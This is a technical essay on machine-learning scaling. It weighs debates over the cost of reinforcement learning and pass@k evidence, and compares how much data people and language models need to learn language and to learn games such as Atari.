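Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes through longer answers, and that if a model can already solve a task with more inference, adding inference often takes less compute than adding reinforcement learning. But further training can bring some tasks within reach that the model could not otherwise solve with any amount of inference.

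Epoch AI disputes both the 10,000-fold estimate and the idea that high inference costs will last. It objects that Ord's slopes come from a few points on a chart whose compute axis had no numbers. Ord's November revision had already addressed the missing numbers by including a version of the chart with relative compute marked on the axes, but the small number of points remains a problem.

Better methods could also make the slope steeper. Epoch AI cites a published training recipe with more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method that compares attempts within a group, although the recipe used much less compute than o1 or o3. If OpenAI's slope doubled, the estimated increase in compute needed for a GPT-sized step would fall from a factor of a million to a factor of a thousand.

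The choice of training problems also affects how much a model improves. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to 48,000 maths problems, the model scored 46.2% on AIME 2024 after 200 updates, instead of 33.1%. Under their log-linear fit, the run on maths alone would have needed about ten times the compute to gain those 13 points. A curve from 2024 is therefore a poor guide to what a developer could achieve two years later with better problems and a better training recipe.

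Epoch AI replies that the inference cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold per year. Epoch's rough estimate for the overall trend is a factor of 5 to 10 per year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

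Epoch cautions that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use, so costs may be falling more slowly than benchmarks suggest. Falling costs also help most with abilities that models already have. A user who always wants the newest ability pays the high initial price each time, and Ord's argument is mainly about that user.

Ord commented on Epoch's reply but does not appear to have published an answer. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, which predates the reply, he said that the gains from reinforcement learning were not sustainable. He expected developers to return to getting what they could from pretraining, and then to use a mixture of all three kinds of scaling.

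### Reinforcement learning's share of training compute

How much longer developers can scale up reinforcement learning without adding much to total training compute depends on how much they already do. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, we can estimate this from the number of attempts. If the attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, they totaled 53 billion. At 8N operations per token, that is as much compute as pretraining on 71 billion tokens, or about 0.5% of the 14.8 trillion used in pretraining.

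*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. It reports the GPU-hours used in every stage of Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

| Model | Share of reinforcement learning | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | about 0.5% of operations | Calculated from the number of attempts, assuming 10,000 tokens each |
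| First reasoning models (2024) | about 1% of compute | Ord's rough estimate |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion parameters, final run | at most 8% of GPU-hours | Measured, including a smaller stage of training on preferences |
| Olmo 3, whole project | 17% of GPU-hours | Measured, including experiments and failed runs |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 50% of compute | Ord's reading of a chart from xAI |

These shares are hard to compare because they depend heavily on whether compute is measured in operations or GPU-hours. In its final run, the larger Olmo reasoning model trained on 18.7 billion tokens of its own attempts. At 8N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, this is 4.8 × 10²¹ operations. That would have taken about 3,300 GPU-hours if each chip had run at about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a common rate in pretraining. The model-specific training took about 97,000 GPU-hours.

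Most of that time went to generating the attempts, which averaged over 10,000 tokens. A model generates them one token at a time, which uses the chips inefficiently. Generating a token takes only a quarter of the operations in the 8N count, but Morrison and colleagues found that generating a batch of attempts took about eight times as long as training on it. The training chips sat idle about 75% of the time. A share measured in GPU-hours is therefore the better guide to a budget, but a developer may be able to do much more reinforcement learning on the same chips by generating attempts faster.

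Experiments also add a lot to the compute required. Olmo's developers spent between 91% and 93% of their reinforcement learning GPU-hours on development and the rest on the final runs. Counting only the final run would therefore badly underestimate the compute needed for a new recipe.

Grok 4 is the only model in the table for which reinforcement learning could clearly no longer be scaled up cheaply, and the evidence is a single chart from a launch video. In late 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. Models have kept improving since then, as METR's time horizons show. Cheng, Huang and colleagues note that Meta reported steady gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, which fits the straight lines in OpenAI's charts. This continued improvement does not show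 whether reinforcement learning has become too expensive, because Ord had allowed for another jump or two, and later gains may come as much from pretraining, better problems or longer answers. To test his forecast, a developer would have to publish scores at a fixed answer length and the compute spent on each stage of training.

### How pass@k compares models

So far, the benefit of reinforcement learning has meant a higher score on one attempt. Such a score can rise because the model has learned to solve new problems or because it solves the same problems more reliably. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem with pass rate p, it is

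pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark score is the average pass rate over its problems. Suppose that before reinforcement learning, a model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. Afterwards, it solves 70 of them 50% of the time and never solves the other 30.

| Attempts per problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 35% |
| 16 | 56% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

The trained model is much better on one attempt, but the original overtakes it at about 24 attempts. Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. According to Shen and colleagues' summary of the study, the original models matched or beat their trained versions when both were given many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens reasoning patterns that the original model already tends to use.

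*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) came to a different conclusion. According to its title, prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries", and Cheng, Huang and colleagues cite it for the finding that longer training can widen the range of problems a model solves. They tested both claims with 1,024 attempts at each problem. The table shows their results for the Qwen3 model.

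| Benchmark | Original, 1 attempt | Maths training, 1 attempt | Original, 1,024 attempts | Maths training, 1,024 attempts | Maths and code training, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| CodeContests | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
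| BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% | 67.0% |

Maths training raised the single-attempt score in every row. With 1,024 attempts, the trained model scored lower than the original on two benchmarks, higher on two others, and about the same on CodeContests, a set of programming problems. The clearest gain was on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved. Google's Gemma 3 also solved more BoxNet problems in 1,024 attempts after maths training (30%, up from 16%), although its single-attempt score fell. Its score on AIME 2025 fell from 66.7% to 60.0%, whereas Qwen3's rose.

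Yue's pattern was the most common in these experiments, especially in maths. The results also match *ProRL*'s finding that coverage tends to grow where the original model rarely succeeds. I think the two findings are compatible once we account for how hard the problems were for the original model.

### Lucky guesses, rare strategies and new abilities

Some of the results at large k are weak evidence about reasoning. GPQA-Diamond's science questions have four options each, so a random guesser would answer 99% of them correctly at least once in 16 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a random guesser would get 64% of them within 1,024 attempts. A model that produces a wider variety of wrong answers can therefore score higher at large k. Cheng, Huang and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues showing that checking the reasoning as well as the answer can change which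 model scores higher. Each AIME also has only 30 problems, so the fall from 90.0% to 83.3% was a difference of two problems.

Pass@k can also rise without the model learning a new strategy. With 1,024 attempts, a problem whose pass rate is 1 in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of counting as solved. If training raises the pass rate to 1 in 100, the problem is almost certain to count as solved, even though the score on one attempt hardly changes. Cheng, Huang and colleagues prove that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k.

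They also had a language model sort 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions by method. The original Qwen3 model used an average of 3.24 different methods per question, and the version trained on maths used 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in any of the original model's answers to the same question. On one coding problem, all 16 of the original model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 answers after training used a faster binary search.

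Such methods may not have been new to the model. A method that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from a set of 16 answers 44% of the time. Shen and colleagues could look more closely in chess by estimating the probability a model gave to every legal move, averaged over 128 samples of its reasoning. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. This helps explain why pass@16 stayed nearly flat for their larger models while the score on one attempt rose. More pretraining often raised pass@16 more than using the same compute for reinforcement learning.

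Even if reinforcement learning only makes existing steps more likely, it can give a model an ability it lacked in practice. If a solution has ten steps and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time, it would succeed about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the model succeeds 35% of the time. It could not learn this from the full problem, where it would almost never succeed, but it might learn the steps separately on easier problems. Testing the original model on the full problem would not reveal that it could sometimes do every step, for any feasible number of attempts.

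The value of extra attempts depends on whether the user can recognise a correct answer. On AIME 2024, the original Qwen3 model solved 32.3% of problems in four attempts, about as many as the version trained on maths solved in one. Four attempts could replace the training if an automatic check were available to pick out the correct answer. Otherwise the user can't tell which of the four answers to use, so the higher score on one attempt is a real gain even if the model has learned nothing new.

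### Gains on other tasks

Ord suspects that reinforcement learning will improve models more narrowly because it gives them little information to learn from. Pretraining covers nearly everything people write about, so a better score on one subject used to come with improvements on many others. He expects this to happen less when developers train heavily on chosen tasks.

The experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues give this idea mixed support. They trained Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on the same maths problems and tested both on 14 benchmarks outside maths. Qwen3 improved on eight and got worse on six, while Gemma 3 improved on four and got worse on ten.

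| Benchmark | Qwen3, before | Qwen3, after | Gemma 3, before | Gemma 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 75.5% | 87.4% | 80.9% | 82.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.4% | 35.3% | 30.5% | 30.8% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2% | 59.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |

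Their theory of shifting strategies offers an explanation. Performance on another task improves if the task requires strategies that work for maths, and declines if training has suppressed the strategies it requires. The outcome also depends on which strategies the original model preferred, which would explain why the same training problems moved ToolUse and ACPBench scores in opposite directions for the two models.

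The Qwen3 model that imitated 40,000 solutions also got worse at other tasks, falling from 30.9% to 4.1% on ToolUse and from 66.2% to 22.0% on IFEval. It gained more on the AIME than the model trained by reinforcement learning, but lost far more elsewhere. Information per token does not explain that difference, since imitation provided more of it. To predict whether a gain in maths will carry over to other work, a forecaster has to measure the transfer for the particular model and mix of training problems.

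## Comparing people and models on the data needed to learn language

During pretraining, language models use far more data than people do. To estimate how much more, a forecaster has to count the words a person hears and reads and the tokens a model trains on, then decide what else to count for each.

### Counting words and tokens

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel assumes a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 15 waking hours a day, that comes to 11 million words a year, or about 200 million by age 18. His range for frontier models starts at about ten trillion tokens, 50,000 times the person's total. A hundred trillion would be 500,000 times. Patel calls the difference "close to a million fold", but a ratio of a million would require 200 trillion tokens. An essay on LessWrong, an online forum, lists recent open models trained on 15 to 40 trillion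 tokens, so the lower part of his range has better support.

Child-language research gives similar or lower word counts. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) used transcripts of 42 children, who heard about 1,537 words an hour from adults, or 561,000 words a month at 12 waking hours a day. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) cites an estimate of 13,000 words a day, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) gives about 10 million words a year. The table extends each rate to age 18 and converts words to tokens at 1.4 tokens per word, a conversion Patel leaves out.

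| Estimate | Words by age 18 | Ratio to 15 trillion tokens | Ratio to 40 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 words a day | 85 million | 125,000 | 330,000 |
| 561,000 words a month (Frank) | 121 million | 88,000 | 240,000 |
| 10 million words a year | 180 million | 60,000 | 160,000 |
| 2,000 words an hour (Patel) | 200 million | 54,000 | 140,000 |

Frank checked four other sets of recordings and found that the hourly rate barely changed between 8 and 36 months, but it is unlikely to stay constant until age 18. Reading for an hour a day at 200 words a minute would add another 4.4 million words a year. *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) warns that some of the underlying studies counted words while others counted utterances or hours, so comparing them requires rough conversions. These problems might change the ratio by a factor of two or three, which matters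 little when the ratio is around 100,000.

A larger problem is that the ratio compares the data used by people and models that end up with different abilities. A frontier model's training text also teaches it dozens of languages, programming and far more facts than any person knows. For some parts of language, the gap at equal ability is much smaller. According to *Age-Dependent Analysis and Stochastic Generation of Child-Directed Speech* (2024), the best small models come close to human grammatical competence with about as many words as a child has heard by 12 to 14. For other abilities, the gap remains large. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) write in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that large models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as people and still do worse on many tests.

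### Sight and the other senses

A child hears words while looking at things, touching them and moving around, whereas a model trained on text can only connect words to other words. The LessWrong essay estimates how much visual data a child receives by age 12. It assumes a million fibres in each optic nerve, about 10 bits per second per fibre (based on recordings from guinea-pig retinas), and 20% extra information from having a second eye:

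10⁶ fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 × 2 × 10⁸ waking seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

At about 4 bits per token, 40 trillion tokens of text contain 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. On this count, the child has received 15 times as much information as the model.

Patel's estimate is far lower. He thinks a person's total, including the senses, would be tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. A total of 100 billion by age 18 is about 280 tokens per second, while the essay's figure for the eyes is equivalent to 3 million per second, at 4 bits per token. Most of those bits describe a scene that has hardly changed since the previous second, so the useful amount is probably much smaller, but neither source measures it. With Patel's 100 billion tokens, a model trained on 40 trillion has only 400 times as much data as a person.

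Patel replies that people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, makes the same argument in a comment on the essay. He estimates that vision supplies over 99% of sensory data, though he says he did not double-check the figure. If people can lose nearly all that data and still learn language normally, the volume of sensory data cannot be the main reason they need so few words.

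I find this convincing about the volume of data, but less so about contact with the world in general. A blind child still handles objects, moves around and gets responses from other people. The essay's guess is that the other senses together supply about as much information as vision, so a blind child would lose only about half the total. Byrnes also mentions deafblind people, which strengthens his case because they lack hearing too. Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words, but he gives no count, and a child with signing parents may see as much language as a hearing child hears.

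### What evolution could have stored

The human genome is too small for evolution to have given people anything like the parameters that pretraining gives a model. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can hold 2 bits, for a total of 750 megabytes, whereas frontier models take up terabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes for the genome allows a full byte for each base pair.) The brain has roughly 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so the genome could supply at most 0.00006 bits for each one.

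Even a small prior can save a lot of data, though. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings and objectives for learning, which would take up little space in the genome. The essay gives curiosity as an example of an inborn drive that helps a learner find useful experience. If this is right, people need less data because they have a better way of learning, and the genome's size suggests that a fairly short program could describe it. Finding that program could still be hard. The essay points out that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to shape our drives.

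Patel also argues that evolution cannot explain why a trained model still needs so many examples of each new skill. An educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. The essay replies that a language model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once. This is a good reply for tasks whose instructions fit in a prompt, but the model learns the interface only in context, so it has to read the documentation again in the next session.

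### The limit on what model size can do

Larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so people might learn efficiently because their brains are large. If we treat each synapse as a parameter, the brain is about 20 times the size of a frontier model by Patel's figures. The essay gets a ratio of 15 from the rumoured size of Claude Mythos.

The three-term Chinchilla formula limits how much data extra parameters can save. Take a compute-optimal model with N parameters, trained on D tokens. At the best split, αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the parameter term is β/α times the data term. The loss above the floor is therefore

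(1 + β/α) · B/D^β

Now give the model unlimited parameters but only D′ tokens. The parameter term disappears, which leaves B/D′^β. The two losses are equal when

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With Hoffmann's unrounded constants, an infinitely large model would need less data than a compute-optimal model to reach the same loss, by a factor of 1.84^3.51, or 8.5. With the corrected constants, the factor is 2.05^2.73, or about 7. Patel rounds this limit to ten. A model 20 times the compute-optimal size would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about four.

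We can also apply the formula to a person's lifetime of words, about 280 million tokens. With unlimited parameters and the corrected constants, the predicted loss is 3.51 nats. A compute-optimal model with 78 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens, would reach the same loss. That model is smaller than the smallest GPT-2, whose command of language is far below an adult's. Patel concludes that humans "are on a different scaling curve altogether".

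### How far to trust the limit

The limit depends on where the comparison starts. Developers often train models on more text than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, write that frontier models are up to 100 times "overtrained" in this sense. If a model has k times the best number of tokens per parameter, the limit becomes

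(1 + (β/α) · k^β)^(1/β)

With the corrected constants, this is 29 for k = 10 and about 180 for k = 100. Model size could therefore explain much more of the gap than Patel's factor of ten suggests, though 180 is still far below 50,000.

Patel says that different constants would not change the nature of the result, which is true for constants close to the fitted ones. But if α and β were both 0.1, the limit for a compute-optimal model would be about 1,000, and if both were 0.064, it would be 50,000. The standard errors of the fitted exponents are only 0.02, so exponents that low would require the curve to behave differently outside the range of the data.

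The argument does extrapolate well outside that range. Hoffmann and colleagues used at least 5 billion tokens per run, about 18 times a person's lifetime total, and their largest models had about 16 billion parameters. The few runs with very little text per parameter did worse than the formula predicts. An enormous model trained with the same method on only a person's lifetime total would therefore probably have a loss even higher than 3.51 nats, which strengthens Patel's argument.

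A more serious weakness is that the formula describes only one way of training. A method that makes better use of each token would have different constants and a different limit. Loss is also an odd measure for comparing models with people. According to the essay, language models were already better than people at predicting the next token by 2022. People do better with so little data at other things, such as understanding what they read, which the formula does not predict.

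Frank's study offers more direct evidence that people are on a different curve. He analysed parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say between 8 and 36 months. In his model, the logarithm of a child's odds of saying a word rises linearly with the logarithm of age, with slope κ. Every hour of speech counts equally if κ is 1, and later hours count for more if it is higher. His estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across five groups of children.

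Suppose a child has a 50% chance of saying a particular word at 24 months. With a κ of 11, the chance rises to 79% by 27 months. With a κ of 1, it would not reach 79% until the child was more than seven years old.

Frank then trained GPT-2 models on between half a million and 24 million words of conversation with children. The models' κ stayed close to 1, and each doubling of the data removed about 20% of the remaining excess loss. Children, by contrast, gained more from each further increase in experience than from the one before.

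Frank suggests that children's memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and that they use the words they know to work out new ones. The study does not show how much each contributes. The reports measure how much children talk as well as what they know. The result supports Patel's view of the first three years, but gives little evidence about how adults learn.

### Models trained on a child's share of words

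The BabyLM Challenge asks researchers to train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) conclude from the first round that a human-scale amount of text is enough for a model to learn robust generalisations about language, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning. Successful entries trained on shorter passages or trained a student model to copy a teacher model.

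Models trained on less text perform worse. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) trained models on 8.5 million words of speech to children and tested how they turned statements into questions. The models preferred rules based on word order to rules based on sentence structure, an error children very rarely make. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of speech around individual children. The models' grammar improved acceptably with more text, but their grasp of meaning and knowledge of the world improved less than in models trained on synthetic text.

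The challenge also tests, on a small scale, whether sensory input and social contact help. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the previous round, no entry trained on images and text beat the organisers' baselines, and no entry that learned by interacting with another model beat the best text-only entries. This is only weak evidence against the sensory explanation, because there were few entries of either kind and captioned pictures are a poor substitute for what a child experiences.

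In the 2024 round, entries that used more compute tended to do better. The organisers now limit training to about ten passes through the text, partly because they think it unrealistic for a child to encounter every sentence hundreds of times. All entries have the same data limit, so the results rank methods but don't measure how much data each one saves.

### Getting more from a fixed amount of text

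Other researchers have measured how much text a new method saves by asking how much more a standard method would need to match it. The simplest way to save text is to train on it more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, which found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as the same amount of new text. After that, the benefit of repetition falls quickly.

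*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) used 200 million tokens and assumed unlimited compute. Large models trained with the standard method start to memorise the text. Stronger regularisation, which discourages extreme parameter values, prevented this, so the loss kept falling as the models grew. Using an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models, lowered the loss further. When extrapolated to unlimited compute, the combined method needed 5.17 times less data than the baseline. A single model one-eighth the size of the ensemble, trained to imitate it, kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit.

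Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further with a model of 1.8 billion parameters and 100 million tokens of web text. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate during training and saved a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. After the first few cycles, each copy also learned from the predictions of the one before. They then combined the copies, giving more weight to those that helped most on held-out text. After 960 total passes through the text, the combined model did as well as the standard method would with 12.9 times the data, or 16 times when measured by average accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks.

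This saving is larger than the 7- to 8.5-fold limit on the saving from adding parameters to a compute-optimal model. The baselines differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but the result supports the objection that the limit applies to only one training method. However, by the 6ND rule, the 960 passes take about 10²¹ FLOP, which is enough to train a compute-optimal model on about 60 billion tokens of new text. A developer who still has new text would get a much better model by using it instead.

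Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which the LessWrong essay describes, creates new training text from existing text. Yang and colleagues (2025) found pairs of related documents in a collection, trained a model to write the second document of each pair from the first, and used its output as extra training text. This worked better than repeating the collection, and gave up to about 60% of the improvement on question answering that 20 times as much unique text would have given. The benefit of more text does not grow in proportion to the amount, so this result does not mean the method was equivalent to having 12 times as much text.

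Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on data that contained no language, then on ordinary text. The initial data came from cellular automata, grids of symbols in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. The model learned to predict how these grids would develop, which requires working out a hidden rule from examples. According to the essay, about 160 million tokens of this data made later training 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Ordinary web text helped less when used in the same preliminary stage, even with ten times as many tokens.

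Stern and colleagues reproduced the benefit but found that it depended on how they initialised the models. With the original starting values, training on automata first reduced perplexity, a measure derived from loss, by 5.4%. With smaller starting values for the embeddings, both models improved and the difference disappeared. After they tuned the initialisation for each method, the automata still helped when the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of ordinary text, but not when it had a billion. When they split a fixed amount of compute between automata and ordinary text, the automata never improved the loss. Even with just 100 million tokens of ordinary text, repeating the text worked better than adding automata.

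| Method | Ordinary text | Reported data saving |
|---|---|---|
| Up to four passes (Muennighoff and colleagues) | varied | almost 4 times |
| Regularisation and ensembles (*Pre-training under infinite compute*) | 200 million tokens | 5.17 times, extrapolated to unlimited compute |
| Combined copies from repeated training cycles (Mandal and colleagues) | 100 million tokens | 12.9 times on loss, 16 times on benchmarks |
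| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining (Yang and colleagues) | runs of up to 1 trillion tokens | no single figure; up to 60% of the gain from 20 times the text |
| Cellular automata first (Lee and colleagues) | varied | 1.4 to 1.6 times faster training; no saving at equal compute when Stern and colleagues tested it |

Several of these methods repeat the text, so their savings overlap and a forecaster cannot multiply them together. Even a 16-fold saving would only reduce a 50,000-fold gap to about 3,000-fold.

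### How much past progress came from data

Methods like these have had little influence on how developers train models, because new text has been cheap. Patel and Han (September 2026) tried to measure what drove progress in pretraining. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public training recipe and one public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks.

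Models reached the same score with 12.0 times less compute when trained on the 2025 text instead of the 2019 text, and with 3.7 times less when trained with the 2025 recipe instead of the 2019 one. Idahl, in *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, cites reported gains of 6 to 9 times from better data, which is somewhat lower than the 12.0 times but of a similar size.

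If the two savings were independent, together they would come to 44 times. Patel and Han say they are mostly independent, because adding a score for the text and a score for the recipe explains 88% of the variation in results. But when they changed both at once, the improvement was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. On those figures, a developer who already had the 2025 text would have gained only about 25% more from the 2025 recipe. The savings therefore seem to overlap considerably, or the measurements are too noisy to separate them.

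Patel and Han also caution that their models were very small. Small models benefit more from carefully filtered text, while many improvements in training methods matter mainly because they keep very large runs stable. Patel and Han cite an earlier estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that put the total gain at about threefold a year.

These figures measure savings in compute, not in text. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the best number of training tokens grows roughly as C^0.49, where C is compute, so a 15-fold saving in compute corresponds to using about 3.7 times fewer tokens. If that pace continued, closing a 50,000-fold gap would take about 50 years, or about 20 at Ho's pace. I wouldn't use either figure as a forecast. Developers had little reason to save text during those years, and much of the measured gain came from filtering the same web pages more carefully, which cannot continue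 indefinitely. Filtering also improves the training text without making the model a better learner. Frank notes that parents do not usually adjust their speech closely to a child's level, so children do not seem to depend on anything similar.

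## Comparing people and machines at games, driving and unfamiliar puzzles

Games allow a closer comparison than language does, because a person and a machine can start the same game from the beginning while a program counts what each does. A fair comparison requires the same task and the same unit of experience for both learners, and the researcher has to say what each knew beforehand. Units are easy to mix up. An Atari console draws 60 frames a second, but most agents choose a new action only every fourth frame, so an hour of play is 216,000 frames or 54,000 decisions. Comparing a machine's frames with a person's decisions makes the machine appear to need four times as much experience as it does.

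Prior knowledge is harder to equalise. Prinster (2019), in *On sample efficiency in artificial and biological agents*, designed tasks for both kinds of agent and let each learn for an initial period before counting samples. This evens out some of their prior knowledge, but not what an animal inherits. Other researchers have measured how much prior knowledge matters by hiding familiar cues from people or by building human concepts into a program.

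### How people improve with practice

Newell and Rosenbloom (1981) collected data on many skills and found that the time a task takes falls as a power of the amount of practice:

T = T∞ + B · n^(−α)

T is the time taken on the nth attempt, T∞ is the fastest possible time, and B and α are constants. This power law of practice has the same form as a scaling law with a floor, but that does not by itself show that people and neural networks learn alike.

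Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) objected that the evidence for power laws came from averaged data. They refitted 7,910 learning series from 475 people and found that exponential curves fitted better than power laws in every set of unaveraged data. On an exponential curve, each attempt cuts the time that can still be saved by the same percentage.

A small example shows how averaging changes the shape of a learning curve. Two people each start 10 seconds slower than their fastest possible time. From one session to the next, the fast learner cuts the remaining gap by half and the slow learner cuts it by a tenth. The last two columns show a power law and an exponential, each fitted to the logarithm of the two learners' average gap over the first ten sessions.

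| Session | Fast learner (seconds above best) | Slow learner | Average | Power-law fit | Exponential fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| **20 (forecast)** | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

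The power law fits the average better than the exponential does, with an R² of 0.989 against 0.956, even though both people follow exact exponentials. The average drops quickly while the fast learner is improving, then slowly once only the slow learner has much left to gain. But by session 20, the power law's forecast is nearly twice the true average.

Comparing a machine with individual people is therefore safer than comparing it with a group's average curve. Finding a power law in data from both people and networks is also weak evidence that they learn in the same way, because machines' learning curves are averages too. In the skills theory of scaling, a smooth power law comes from many separate skills that a model learns one at a time.

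### From years of StarCraft to two hours of Atari

The best-known example of machines needing far more practice than people is AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster, the game's top league. A person can become competitive at StarCraft in well under a year. The usual figure for AlphaStar, up to 200 years of play, comes from DeepMind's January 2019 announcement and describes each agent in an earlier version. One estimate for the Grandmaster version is 13,300 years of self-play, after it had learned to imitate about 18 years of recorded human games. DeepMind trained a league of agents against one another, so the total depends heavily on which agents' play is counted.

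AlphaStar's developers wanted a strong player and could simulate as many games as they liked. Neither they nor the developers of the Craftax agents had much reason to limit how much experience their agents used. Researchers have to set such a limit to find out how little experience a machine needs.

The Atari 100k test does this. An agent gets 100,000 decisions, or just under two hours of play, in each of 26 games. Its score in each game is then rescaled:

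normalised score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

A score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches the human player. DQN, DeepMind's 2015 system, had a median score of 0.959 on these games after 200 million frames of each, or 39 days of continuous play. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to beat the human player on both mean and median score after only two hours of play per game. It reached a median of 1.16 with a five-hundredth of DQN's data. In *EfficientZero V2* (2024), Wang, Liu and colleagues raised the median to 1.29 and the mean to 2.43.

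| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Qbert | 164 | 13,455 | 16,058 | 1.2 |
| Ms Pacman | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 | 0.29 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

The mean gives too favourable a picture, because a few games allow a fast and accurate player to score many times the human total. Five of the 26 games supply two-thirds of it, and the mean for the other 21 is about 1.1. The agent beat the human score in 15 games and fell short in 11. (Recalculating from the published game scores gives an overall mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23, slightly different from the reported figures.)

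Some of the failures reflect poor exploration more than slow learning. CURL, a much weaker agent overall, scored 26.7 in Freeway, where EfficientZero V2 scored zero, so a machine can learn that game in two hours. EfficientZero V2 probably never found the first reward. Private Eye is a harder case, since the best machine that Wang and colleagues compared scored only 882. The two-hour limit counts only real play, but EfficientZero V2 gets extra practice by planning inside a learned model of each game.

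A game score also measures only part of what a player has learned. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) conjectures that a competent player of Frostbite, another of the Atari games, could switch to a different goal with little or no new practice. An agent that has learned only which actions raise the score would have to start learning again. Atari 100k never changes the goal, so it doesn't test for this difference.

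### What players know before they start

An Atari agent usually starts with random parameters, while a person already knows what ladders, keys and monsters are. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this knowledge helps by altering a simple platform game so that players could not use some of it. One version replaced the recognisable objects with plain blocks. Others added distracting blocks, covered the background with textures that hid which surfaces and ladders a player could use, or made objects with the same function look different. Another turned the game on its side, so that gravity no longer pulled downwards.

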